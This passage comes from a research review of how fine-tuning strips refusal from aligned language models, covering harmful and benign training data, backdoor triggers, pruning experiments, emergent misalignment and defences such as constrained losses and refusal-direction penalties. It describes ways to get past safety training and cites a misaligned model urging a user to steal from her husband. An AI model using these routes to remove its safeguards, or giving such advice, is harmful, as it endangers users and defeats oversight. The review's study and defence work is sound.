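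Guan and colleagues' score doesn't use information about harm or refusal, yet it worked about as well, which complicates the idea that damaging examples are the ones that resemble harmful data. An example may have a long gradient because the model was inclined to refuse the request, or only because the answer has an unusual style. Measuring how often the aligned model refused the selected requests would help tell these explanations apart.

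### Scoring single examples by how they move the weights

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a different team (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked models' weights throughout training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful data and called the resulting change in the weights a danger direction. They derived a safety direction from further safety training. When they trained the same models on Alpaca or Dolly, which are benign datasets, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction.

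The overlap looks like direct evidence for a shared route, but part of it may come from the training method. The researchers made the danger direction by training on requests and answers, as in benign fine-tuning, but used preference training to make the safety direction. Any two runs that train on requests and answers might overlap simply because both teach the model to imitate written answers. A direction from a harmless fine-tune that leaves refusal intact would be a good control.

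In Qwen3-8B, most of the drift along the danger direction came before most of the loss in safety. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during that drift, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. The researchers suggest that the model can drift a limited amount before refusal collapses.

They went on to score single examples by the weight change that one training step would cause:

$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_{m}\big(\mathbf{u}_m(z)\cdot\mathbf{d}_m - \mathbf{u}_m(z)\cdot\mathbf{s}_m\big)$$

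For each weight matrix *m*, **u** is the direction of the change that example *z* would cause, **d** is the danger direction and **s** is the safety direction, all scaled to length one. To test the score, they drew five groups of 1,000 examples from different parts of the ranking and trained a separate model on each. The table gives attack success rates for Dolly, using one of their two danger directions.

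| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

Attack success fell at every step in 10 of 12 settings across both datasets and both danger directions. It did so in one of six settings with the gradient measure from He et al. and in none with the measure from Guan et al., although both teams designed their methods to find the most damaging examples rather than to rank a whole dataset. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ranked examples correctly for the 14B and 32B versions and for Llama-3.1-8B.

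The 10 out of 12 result somewhat overstates how well the method predicts damage. The score depends on which checkpoint of the model supplies the weight changes, and the researchers normally used the one where safety was most sensitive. In three settings they used a lower-ranked checkpoint, they say because the first choice failed to predict the damage consistently. This partly tuned the method to the outcome it was supposed to predict. Even so, the gaps between the highest and lowest groups are large, so the weight changes do help predict risk.

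### Ordinary requests that the model never refused

The account doesn't cover most ordinary instructions, because an aligned model already answers them before fine-tuning. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 3% of 200 Alpaca instructions before training. Yet Cao and colleagues found that training the same model on Alpaca made it comply with between a third and three fifths of harmful requests.

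Wang and colleagues' mixing experiment on Llama-3.2-3B suggests that the few mistaken refusals are not responsible for the damage. When a tenth of the training examples came from their set of requests that tend to trigger refusal, attack success reached only 11%, compared with 94% when all of them did. A dataset with even fewer such requests should do less damage, unless some other process contributes.

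Their own comparison also supports this. One of their benign sets was a hundred Alpaca examples chosen by He and colleagues' method. The aligned model refused 2% of these requests, but training on them raised harmfulness on HarmBench to 2.24, compared with 1.69 for ordinary Alpaca data. Something other than mistaken refusals must have made those examples more damaging.

A broader version of the account might still work, in which training on requests that the model already answers strengthens a general habit of answering or makes certain opening words more likely. That would weaken refusal even though the model never had to overcome a refusal in training. But Wang and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about this, because ordinary data did almost no damage in their setup. The narrower account they tested is a good explanation for one kind of harmful benign data, but probably not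 for most of what Cao and colleagues observed.

### What similar gradients leave open

Even when harmful and harmless data teach a model the same behavior, the model may learn it through different internal changes. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two harmful and two harmless datasets, and compared the weight changes after 25 training steps in only the matrices that determine what information attention passes on. The two harmless datasets had the same answers but differed in whether their requests tended to trigger refusal. The table gives the cosine between each pair of changes. The last column covers the 5% of weights where the two harmless runs differed most.

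| Weight changes compared | All weights measured | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-triggering and ordinary harmless data | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| Refusal-triggering data and first harmful set | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary data and first harmful set | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Refusal-triggering data and second harmful set | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary data and second harmful set | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| The two harmful sets | 0.26 | 0.28 |

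Over all the measured weights, refusal-triggering data resembled harmful data barely more than ordinary data did. Over the selected weights, the difference was somewhat larger for the second harmful set but only 0.03 for the first. This is weak evidence for a shared route, but it isn't strong evidence against one either, because even the two harmful sets had a cosine similarity of only 0.26 with each other.

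The gradients in He and colleagues' study were even less alike. The cosine similarity with the harmful-data gradient was 0.05 for list examples and 0.01 for maths problems. For random examples it was about −0.04, so the first training step on them should have made the harmful answers less likely, but training on them raised attack success from 0% to 13%. The gradients may become more similar later in training, which Springer and colleagues' theory of curved paths would allow.

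The similarity between the changes from benign and harmful data also depends on the starting model. *Attack via Overfitting* found that gradients from the two kinds of data aligned more closely in models that had first learned to refuse indiscriminately. That makes sense if training such a model to answer any request means overcoming a refusal, but an ordinary aligned model does not refuse indiscriminately.

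Gradients and weight changes also don't show which internal states prevent refusal. Lee and colleagues' freezing experiments showed that one harmful dataset can remove refusal by different internal routes, depending on which layers can change. Cao and colleagues' models trained on benign data could still tell harmful requests apart at the request's last token, but their state just before the answer drifted towards the harmless side. Learning to answer instead of refusing could produce that pattern, but so could other changes. A much better test of a shared route would be to apply the same frozen probes to models that refuse equally often after training on refusal-triggering, ordinary or harmful data.

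### Whether identity-shifting data fits

Identity-shifting data at first seems to fit the account. In Wang and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B rarely refused these requests before training, so it had few refusals to unlearn, and the training did little harm.

Other studies found much more damage. Yoon and colleagues' version of identity-shifting training raised the same model's attack success rate from 11% to 24% when they trained all the weights and to 64% with LoRA. In *Attack via Overfitting*, training on a reordered version of the original ten examples led to rates of 48% in Qwen3-8B and 41% in Llama-3-8B. If the model rarely refuses such requests at first, as Wang and colleagues measured, mistaken refusals can't easily explain these results. But neither study reports how often its models initially refused the training requests.

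The new identity may not be the whole explanation either. *Attack via Overfitting* also reports that reordering the ten examples cut attack success in Llama-2-7B from 78% to as little as 8%, though the identity they describe stayed the same. The paper suggests that the repetitive wording of the first few answers matters more. But with so few examples, the order could also affect how well the model learns the identity, so the identity may still play a role.

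Leong and colleagues' measurements are harder to reconcile with a single route. In their Llama-2 models, harmful training weakened the signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the upper layers, while identity-shifting training left it largely intact, even though both models became about equally harmful. The fact that both models learned to answer requests they once refused therefore doesn't guarantee that the same mechanism caused the change.

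## Removing the weights that produce harmful answers

All three kinds of fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing, but the model must still be able to write the harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights behind that ability. They pruned models by setting a small number of weights to zero, then tested whether the models could still give harmful answers once they no longer refused. They also fine-tuned the pruned models on harmless and harmful data, which helps show whether the two kinds of training do different things.

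### Choosing which weights to remove

They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. For each model, they first disabled refusal and collected its answers to 412 AdvBench requests. They then gave every weight *W* a score, where *L* is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the harmful answer:

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

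Setting a weight *W* to zero changes the weight by −*W*, which changes *L* by about −*I*(*W*). A weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 has a score of −0.1. Removing it raises *L* by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer about 10% less likely. If the slope is +0.2 instead, the score is +0.1 and removing the weight makes the harmful answer more likely. Pruning methods usually ignore the sign of the score and would treat these two weights alike. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign and removed only weights with strongly negative scores.

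To protect general ability, they also scored the weights on 412 harmless Alpaca examples. This time they ignored the sign, because a weight with a large effect in either direction may matter for ordinary tasks. They did not remove any weight that ranked near the top of this second list. The remaining weights made up between about 0.0005% and 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 of Llama's 8 billion.

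The score estimates the effect of removing one weight at a time, so it may not accurately predict the effect of removing thousands together. Two controls suggest that it still identifies the weights that produce harmful answers. Removing random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed almost nothing. Removing the next-ranked weights also reduced harmful answers, but by less, especially in the Qwen models.

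### Harmful answers after pruning

The main test used 150 of the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers that were compliant, specific and useful. The table gives average scores before and after pruning.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a jailbreak prompt | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
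| 256 example exchanges in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Refusal weights removed and compliant opening supplied | 0.67 → 0.35 | 0.13 after pruning | 0.46 after pruning |

Many pruned models refused more often, which lowers the score without showing any loss of ability. The last attack is the most informative because it avoids most of this effect by removing the refusal weights and writing the first words of the answer for the model. Under this attack, Llama kept about half of its original score, and Qwen2.5-32B kept more. On AdvBench requests, the best of many pruning settings cut the score by more than 90% in all three models. But the pruning data also came from AdvBench, so the smaller drops on other requests are probably a better guide to how much ability pruning removes.

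Pruning weights linked to one type of harm also reduced others. For example, removing weights chosen from answers about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The researchers separated the categories by hand so that a request about malware that steals personal data, for instance, would not count under both malware and privacy. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped much more with each other than with a set chosen from trivia answers. Harmful answers on unrelated subjects therefore seem to share some internal mechanisms, although a general rise in refusals could explain part of the reduction across categories.

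Pruning reduced general knowledge only slightly, with accuracy on trivia questions falling from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B. It also made the models worse at following instructions, and did much more damage on harmless topics close to ones the models refuse. On ordinary questions about financial advice, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions, but the 14B version now began 73% of its answers with an apology, and the 32B version 46%.

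The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests, though somewhat less accurately. Llama labelled all the harmful requests as harmful, but also 32% of the harmless ones, up from 2%. Qwen2.5-14B identified 90% of the harmful requests, down from 99%. Ratings of the models' explanations of why a request was harmful fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen. The researchers had to supply the opening words of these explanations because the pruned models refused nearly every request to explain a harm.

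Safety training seems to make the weights that produce harmful answers easier to separate from the rest of the model. Pruning cut harmful answers by 92% in the aligned Llama and by 48% in its base model, with a loss of at most five points on trivia questions. This comparison tried to get past refusals only by supplying the opening of the answer, so stronger refusal in the aligned model may explain part of the gap. OLMo-3-7B gives better evidence because its refusal weights were also removed. With a loss of at most ten points, pruning cut harmful answers by 39% in the version trained only to imitate good answers, and by 94% after preference training. Results from one aligned model may therefore not hold for another with lighter safety training.

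### Refusal depends on a few layers, harmful answers on many

Orgad and colleagues also searched for the smallest block of neighbouring layers where pruning had the same effect as pruning the whole model. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough: layers 11 to 15 of 32 in Llama, 24 to 29 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B, and 40 to 46 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. For harmful answers, the block had to cover half of Llama's layers (2 to 17), and half was not enough in either Qwen model.

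The refusal layers end at or just below Lee and colleagues' recovery depths, which are about 15 in Llama and 31 in Qwen2.5-14B. The two methods therefore give roughly the same location for where an aligned model puts together what it needs to refuse. This doesn't mean that every kind of fine-tuning does its damage there, as Lee and colleagues' freezing experiments showed.

Pruning the weights that produce refusal can also damage a model's ability to recognize harmful requests. After the more aggressive of two pruning methods, Qwen2.5-14B classified only 18% of harmful requests as harmful. When asked to explain what was wrong with pirating software, it answered that "pirate software" was ambiguous. Probes that read fine-tuned models' internal states at the end of the request show a much smaller loss of recognition. But the pruning test relied on the model's written answers, and a pruned model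 could still represent a request as harmful internally without reporting it.

### Benign and harmful training on pruned models

If fine-tuning only removes refusal, it should lead to fewer harmful answers from a model that has lost much of its ability to write them. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning pruned and unpruned models on Dolly, then giving them the harmful requests without a jailbreak.

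| Model | Harm score after Dolly, unpruned | Harm score after Dolly, pruned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

Benign training did not bring harmful answers back to the unpruned level in any of the models. The result for Qwen2.5-32B is the least certain, because its gap of 0.07 is not much larger than the variation between the three runs (standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04).

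By contrast, training on 30 harmful requests with compliant answers largely restored harmful answers according to the paper's main text, but only partially according to its appendix. In a talk about the work, Orgad (2026) said the ability to produce them came back almost entirely when the researchers also supplied the opening of the answer. She had tried only 30 examples and thought better training might restore more.

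Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. StrongREJECT scored some answers highly that looked harmful but contained little of use. When the retrained pruned model was asked to develop a tool for writing fake business reviews, it only named the tool and described it in a sentence. That answer scored 0.81, compared with 0.95 for the unpruned model's detailed list of features. When asked for a poem praising wartime genocide, the pruned model condemned the genocide instead, yet it scored higher than the unpruned model's compliant poem (0.47 against 0.36).

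The researchers therefore had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions. After harmful training, and with the opening of the answer supplied, the unpruned models' answers had a median rating of 9. The pruned models' answers were rated lower overall, with more between 1 and 4. Harmful training thus restored the pruned models' compliance more completely than the usefulness of their answers.

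### Unblocking or relearning

One explanation for the contrast is that benign training only unblocks an ability the model already has, while harmful training can also rebuild that ability. Training on Dolly teaches a model to answer, which may weaken its refusals, but Dolly contains no harmful answers to imitate. Training on thirty harmful examples also teaches the model to answer, and it provides harmful answers to imitate.

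The harm scores alone can't confirm this, because they combine two quantities. If refusals score 0, then

$$\text{average score} = a \times u$$

where *a* is the share of requests the model answers and *u* is the average usefulness of those answers. A score of 0.036 could come from a model that answers 4% of requests very well or one that answers 90% of them very badly. Only the second would show that the ability is still missing.

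A rough calculation suggests that stronger refusal explains much of the result in Llama. Under the attack that removed refusal weights and supplied an opening, pruning cut Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. If pruning reduced the usefulness of answers by the same proportion after Dolly, the score should have fallen from 0.300 to about 0.16. It fell to 0.036. The pruned Llama was also the model that refused 70% of ordinary financial questions, so benign training may have had far more refusal to wear down. (The supplied opening may also have helped the pruned model write better answers than it could have begun by itself, which would make the expected score too high.)

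The same calculation is less reliable for the Qwen models because their unpruned scores under that attack come from AdvBench. It predicts scores of about 0.04 for the 14B version and 0.16 for the 32B version, while the measured scores are 0.083 and 0.153. Lost ability could account for the whole reduction in both models.

Another problem is that harmful examples remove more refusal than ordinary instructions even in unpruned models, so they might do better in pruned ones for that reason alone. A fairer test would use harmless data that removes about as much refusal, such as Wang and colleagues' refusal-triggering examples. If a pruned model trained on that data stopped refusing but still gave useless answers, while harmful examples made the answers useful again, that would be strong evidence of relearning.

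Identity-shifting data would be just as informative, but Orgad and colleagues did not include it. The data contains no harmful answers to imitate, so fine-tuning on it probably only unblocks an existing ability to produce them and should do little to restore them in a pruned model.

Even if benign and harmful training differ in this way, the difference may not matter in an ordinary aligned model, which can already write harmful answers. Harmful training doesn't need to rebuild that ability. For instance, the ten examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals could hardly have taught it the content of all its harmful answers. Both kinds of training could remove refusal by the same route in an ordinary model and still affect a pruned model differently.

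"Relearning" here also probably means that the model regained the use of facts it still had. Thirty examples are too few to teach a pruned model the facts behind its harmful answers, so those facts must have survived pruning. Training could have restored their use by changing the zeroed weights back, since the researchers had left them trainable, or by using other weights. Orgad said she had not checked which. She expected the model to recover even if the zeroed weights were held at zero, because in earlier work with a different method, fine-tuning had worked by another route.

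Orgad and colleagues describe the weights as necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, because the weights can't produce an answer without the rest of the model, including the weights that the researchers spared for ordinary tasks. "Necessary" is a little strong, given that the pruned Llama kept half of its harm score under the hardest attack. It also applies only to the model as pruned, since further training can remove the model's dependence on these weights.

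### Bad advice and harmful requests use different weights

Orgad and colleagues extended the method to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow bad data. They used three sets of bad answers to harmless questions about medical advice, extreme sports and risky finance. For each set, they pruned the weights behind the bad answers from the original model, then fine-tuned the pruned model on 5,000 other examples of the same kind. They counted an answer to an open-ended question as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, misaligned and outside the subject of the training data.

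Pruning substantially reduced this broader misbehaviour. It usually worked about as well when the pruning data and the training data covered different subjects. Removing random weights did not help. After training on bad medical advice, an unpruned Qwen2.5-14B told a user who was fed up with her husband to steal from him for leverage, while the pruned version suggested couples therapy.

Pruned models still learned the bad advice. On questions from the training subject, they answered as badly as unpruned models, even on the examples that had guided the pruning. The removed weights therefore seem to matter for how the effects of training spread to other subjects. Drake and Eberstadt found a persona direction in a model's internal states that caused broad misalignment in 2.8% of answers when they transplanted it into a related model. This direction is a possible counterpart to the pruned weights,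 but nobody appears to have tested whether those weights help produce such a direction.

When the researchers instead pruned the weights for answering harmful requests, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. They conclude that complying with harmful requests and becoming broadly misaligned are probably separate phenomena. The comparison is somewhat biased towards that conclusion, because they had tuned one kind of pruning to reduce emergent misalignment and the other to reduce harmful answers. Still, it is some of the best causal evidence that two kinds of harmful training data can depend on different parts of a model. It only covers bad advice and compliance with harmful requests, so we can't tell from it whether benign or identity-shifting data would use either set of weights.

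## Defences tested on more than one kind of fine-tuning

Researchers usually test a defence against one kind of training data. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) counts more than thirty methods for preventing or repairing the loss of refusal, and notes that each is typically tested with its own fine-tuned model, judge and set of methods for comparison. The library evaluates many of these methods in the same way, but only after benign fine-tuning. A few studies have tested the same defence against two or three kinds of data in one model, which is a much better test of whether protection against one kind extends to another.

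### Safety training mostly changes the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest of these tests in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Qi was also the lead author of the 2023 study that introduced the identity-shifting examples. They gave aligned models and their base versions 330 harmful requests, each followed by a harmful answer, and measured how much the two versions' next-token predictions differed at every token of the answer. In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the difference was far larger at the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had mainly taught the models to begin their answers differently.

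Changing the opening of an answer can therefore make a harmful answer much more or much less likely. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully 42% of the time. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests when no opening was supplied, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Guo and colleagues' benignly trained models also refused more often after an opening apology, but the base model's results indicate that such refusals don't require any surviving safety training.

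Fine-tuning also changes the first words of an answer most. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest at the first tokens, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

Benign data produced the same pattern for a different reason. An aligned model tends to begin a helpful answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in many task datasets start with the content. The first updates therefore change the opening tokens a lot, and the researchers suggest that this also disrupts the openings of refusals. On SAMSum, a collection of dialogues with summaries, attack success was 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% after more than 600.

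This could fill a gap in Wang and colleagues' account, which attributes the damage from benign data to training that overcomes the model's mistaken refusals. Most ordinary requests never triggered a refusal, but training on them can still change how answers begin. One could test this by adding the model's usual opening phrase to every SAMSum training answer. If the model still refused harmful requests after this training, the missing phrase would be the likely cause of the original damage.

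### Limiting change at the first tokens

If the first few tokens matter so much, a defence might only need to protect those. Qi and colleagues replaced the ordinary training loss with

$$-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t* of the training answer. The fraction compares its probability in the model being trained with its probability in the aligned model, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the loss constrains the model at that position.

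The gradient shows the effect more plainly. It is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight. If *r* is the fraction in the formula, the weight is

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start of training, *r* is 1 and so is the weight, which means that training begins as usual. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model, its weight falls and it has less influence on further updates. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which gives these weights:

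| Rise in the token's probability | First token | Tokens 2 to 5 | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.06 | 0.000002 | 0.67 |

The weight depends on how far a token's probability has moved, regardless of which token it is. Suppose the aligned model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" one time in a million. A thousandfold rise brings that only to one in a thousand. If the model already gives the first word of a task answer a 5% chance, a tenfold rise takes it to 50%. The loss can therefore allow ordinary learning while resisting the reversal of a confident refusal.

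The researchers tested it on two models, using 100 harmful examples and 100 identity-shifting ones. They made the identity-shifting set by extending the original ten examples by hand in the same format. They also tried a backdoor, in which 200 examples train the model to refuse harmful requests unless the request contains a trigger phrase. Attack success here is the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the top harmfulness score, averaged over three runs.

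| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary loss → constrained loss | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary loss → constrained loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% → 4.6% | 81.6% → 1.9% |
| Identity-shifting examples | 79.5% → 8.1% | 83.6% → 9.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% → 10.9% | 82.3% → 1.9% |
| SAMSum (dialogue summaries) | 23.4% → 3.2% | 2.0% → 2.4% |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4% → 3.2% | 2.8% → 2.4% |
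| GSM8K (maths problems) | 3.3% → 2.0% | 2.9% → 1.7% |

The models still learned the ordinary tasks. The largest drop in performance was on maths in Llama, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The evidence on benign data comes almost entirely from Llama, because ordinary training barely weakened refusal in Gemma.

### The gentle start and the constraint

The constrained runs also included a warm-up, in which the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten updates. Without it, a few large updates could break refusal before the constraint takes hold, because the new loss's weights all start at 1. When the researchers tested the new loss and the warm-up separately in Llama, the results differed for each kind of data.

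| Training data | Neither | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity-shifting examples | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

Warm-up alone prevented nearly all the damage from SAMSum but none from harmful examples. The constraint alone prevented most of the damage from harmful examples but none from SAMSum. Protecting against identity-shifting data required both. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the safety gain comes from the constraint, which is true for harmful examples but not for SAMSum.

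Differences in how much pressure each dataset puts on refusal could explain much of this table, so it doesn't necessarily show three separate routes. SAMSum seems to weaken safety in a short burst at the start of training, so a slower start may be enough to protect it. Harmful examples push directly against refusal in each of 25 passes through the data, and a slower start only delays their effect. The two benign datasets also differ, since the constraint alone worked on the database queries.

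A second defence in the same study shows a similar split. Before any attack, the researchers trained Llama on 256 harmful requests in which the refusal could come after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. This taught the model to stop partway. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced a harmful answer only 2.8% of the time. Later training on SAMSum raised attack success to only 2.1%, but training on harmful examples still raised it to 55.2%, and training on identity-shifting examples raised it to 53.9%.

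Half of the time, the refusal in this extra training came at the start of the answer, as in ordinary safety training, so the benefit might come from more practice at refusing rather than from learning to stop partway through an answer. Guo and colleagues' results are weak evidence against that explanation, because 256 extra safety examples did not protect Llama-3.1-8B when it was fine-tuned on Alpaca, though both the model and the data were different.

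### Does each attack need its own defence?

Qi and colleagues used a single defence to keep attack success in Llama-2-7B-Chat below 10% after both harmful and identity-shifting training. The identity-shifting test was probably demanding, too. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0% on it instead of the usual 1.5%, which suggests that the obedient identity was still in the system prompt during testing, as it was in 2023. Leong and colleagues had concluded from measurements on the same model that the two kinds of training need different defences. As practical advice, that conclusion is too strong.

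Their account of what happens inside the model can still be right. The constraint acts on the probabilities of output tokens, and any internal change must alter those probabilities to affect an answer. A defence at that point could therefore stop both an attack that weakens the refusal signal and one that leaves the signal intact but overrides it.

The constraint may also hide damage that appears later in the answer. Leong and colleagues found that both of their fine-tuned models often produced unsafe content even after a 50-token refusal. The constraint is weak from the sixth token onwards, so it may do little to prevent this. Later work has found ways around defences that protect only the first few tokens. Giving the constrained models the start of a harmful answer, as the researchers did with the aligned model, would show how much damage remains.

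Other results on identity-shifting data are harder to interpret. *LoX* (2025) tests a defence that strengthens the main directions of the weight change made by safety training. In Llama-2-7B, the defence lowered average attack success after identity-shifting training from 84% to 42%, but the three defended runs gave 12%, 38% and 77%. When the model had received less safety training beforehand, the defence raised attack success from 69% to 81%. Results can also vary widely without the defence. In one version of undefended Mistral-7B, the three runs gave 68%, 0% and 42%, so a defence tested on a single run could appear fully effective by chance.

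*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports very low harmfulness under an "identity shifting attack", but the attack differs from the original one of that name. It puts an identity prompt in front of each example in a training set that includes harmful ones. The defence works by giving harmful examples less weight. No example in the original identity-shifting data is openly harmful, so the defence might have nothing to down-weight there.

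### Holding the refusal direction in place

Some defences act on internal states instead of output words. Du and colleagues designed theirs for benign fine-tuning, where it roughly halved attack success in Llama-2. They add this term to the training loss:

$$\alpha\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\left|\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{(\ell)}\!\cdot\mathbf{x}_{j}^{(\ell)}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{(\ell)}\!\cdot\mathbf{x}_{j,\text{aligned}}^{(\ell)}\right|$$

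At each layer *ℓ* and each token *j* of a training answer, the term measures how far the state has moved along the refusal direction since training began. The constant α sets the size of the penalty. As written, the formula covers the answer tokens but not the template's last token, where Cao and colleagues found that the drift follows the loss of refusal. The penalty also applies only to the training examples, so if these are all harmless, it does not directly control how the model represents a harmful request.

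Du and colleagues found that benign training rotated the refusal direction strongly in the deeper layers of all three models they tested, though in Qwen2-7B the rotation was strongest in the middle layers. The penalty reduced this rotation. In Llama-2, attack success was 48% when the penalty applied only to the last layer and 29% when it applied to every layer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that benign training does its damage almost entirely in the last layer, at least in this model.

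They then mixed 100 harmful requests with compliant answers into about 16,700 ordinary examples, so 0.6% of the data was harmful. They ran several published defences on both versions of the data, including Li and colleagues' frozen safety layers. The table gives average attack success for Llama-2-7B-Chat across two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak.

| Defence | Benign data | With 100 harmful examples |
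|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 67.1% |
| Refusal-direction penalty throughout | 28.8% | 56.0% |
| Strong penalty in the early passes only | 20.5% | 39.8% |
| 1,000 safety examples, no penalty | 35.3% | 46.4% |
| Strong early penalty and safety examples | 12.9% | 15.2% |
| Frozen safety layers | 47.4% | 76.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 42.6% | 38.7% |

On benign data, the penalty easily beats the weight repair Safe LoRA, but Safe LoRA does better once the harmful examples are added. Freezing the safety layers helps on benign data but is worse than no defence when harmful examples are present. This comparison was missing from Lee and colleagues' tests of freezing, but its figures don't include the spread between runs, and any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a success.

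Averaging across tests also obscures the basic penalty's failure on plain requests. When harmful examples were mixed into the fine-tuning data, answers to AdvBench requests averaged 3.58 out of 5 for harmfulness with the penalty and 3.42 with no defence. On benign data alone, the penalty had lowered the score from 2.02 to 1.45. Its remaining benefit on the mixed data came from some of the other tests, mainly one set of jailbreaks. A strong early penalty combined with safety examples lowered the AdvBench score on the mixed data to 1.58.

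Du and colleagues argue that ordinary examples lie on one side of the refusal direction, so adding safety examples extends the penalty to the other side. The pattern fits this explanation, but the safety examples also train the model to refuse directly. Without a test that applies the penalty to harmful requests but gives the model no refusals to imitate, it isn't clear how much of the protection comes from holding the refusal direction in place.

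Both this defence and the first-token constraint depend on controlling the start of training. Cao and colleagues found that most of the internal drift happened in the first eighth of their benign training steps. An early change that is hard to reverse later could explain all three results.

### Protecting a group of refusal directions

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect several directions at once, following research in which a cone of directions controls refusal. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small edits to its internal states at chosen layers. If **h** is a state before the edit and **h̃** is the same state afterwards, the penalty is

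$$\lambda\,\big\|P\,(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}-\mathbf{h})\big\|^2$$

where *P* keeps only the part of the change that lies within the space of the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength. An edit can move a state in any other direction without adding to this penalty.

They measured drift during harmful training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, edits trained without the penalty weakened the states' component in the refusal space by 32%. The refusal space itself also turned, and its drift reached 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no change. With the penalty, the component weakened by 10% and the drift was 0.11. Of the five layers they report, layer 16 drifted most. It is close to the depth at which Lee and colleagues restored refusal by patching after harmful training.

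Attack success fell as the penalty grew, from 41% with no penalty to 12% at a moderate strength and 7% at the highest. This is fairly good evidence that limiting movement in the refusal space protects refusal. Penalising movement in a random space of the same size would show whether these particular directions matter.

The main results look even better, but they compare the method with LoRA. Ten harmful examples led to attack success of about 70% with LoRA, while unpenalised state edits reached only 41% in the drift experiment. Some of the advantage may therefore come from editing states rather than weights.

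| Llama-3.1-8B trained on | Attack success, LoRA → RefusalGuard | Answers rated severely harmful, LoRA → RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 69–75% → 0.9–2.0% | 66–69% → 21–33% |
| Benign data: maths, medical questions or general instructions | 33–40% → 3.5–5.5% | 39–45% → 24–28% |

In the harmful runs with RefusalGuard, at least 98% of the answers count as refusals, yet a separate rating puts between a fifth and a third of the same answers at or near the top of the harmfulness scale. The rating may have scored many proper refusals as harmful. Some answers may also begin with a refusal and then go on to help, as Leong and colleagues' models often did. By the harmfulness rating, the defence reduces the number of severe answers by half to two thirds after harmful training, and by roughly a third to two fifths after benign training. Reading a sample of the answers would settle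 which measure to believe.

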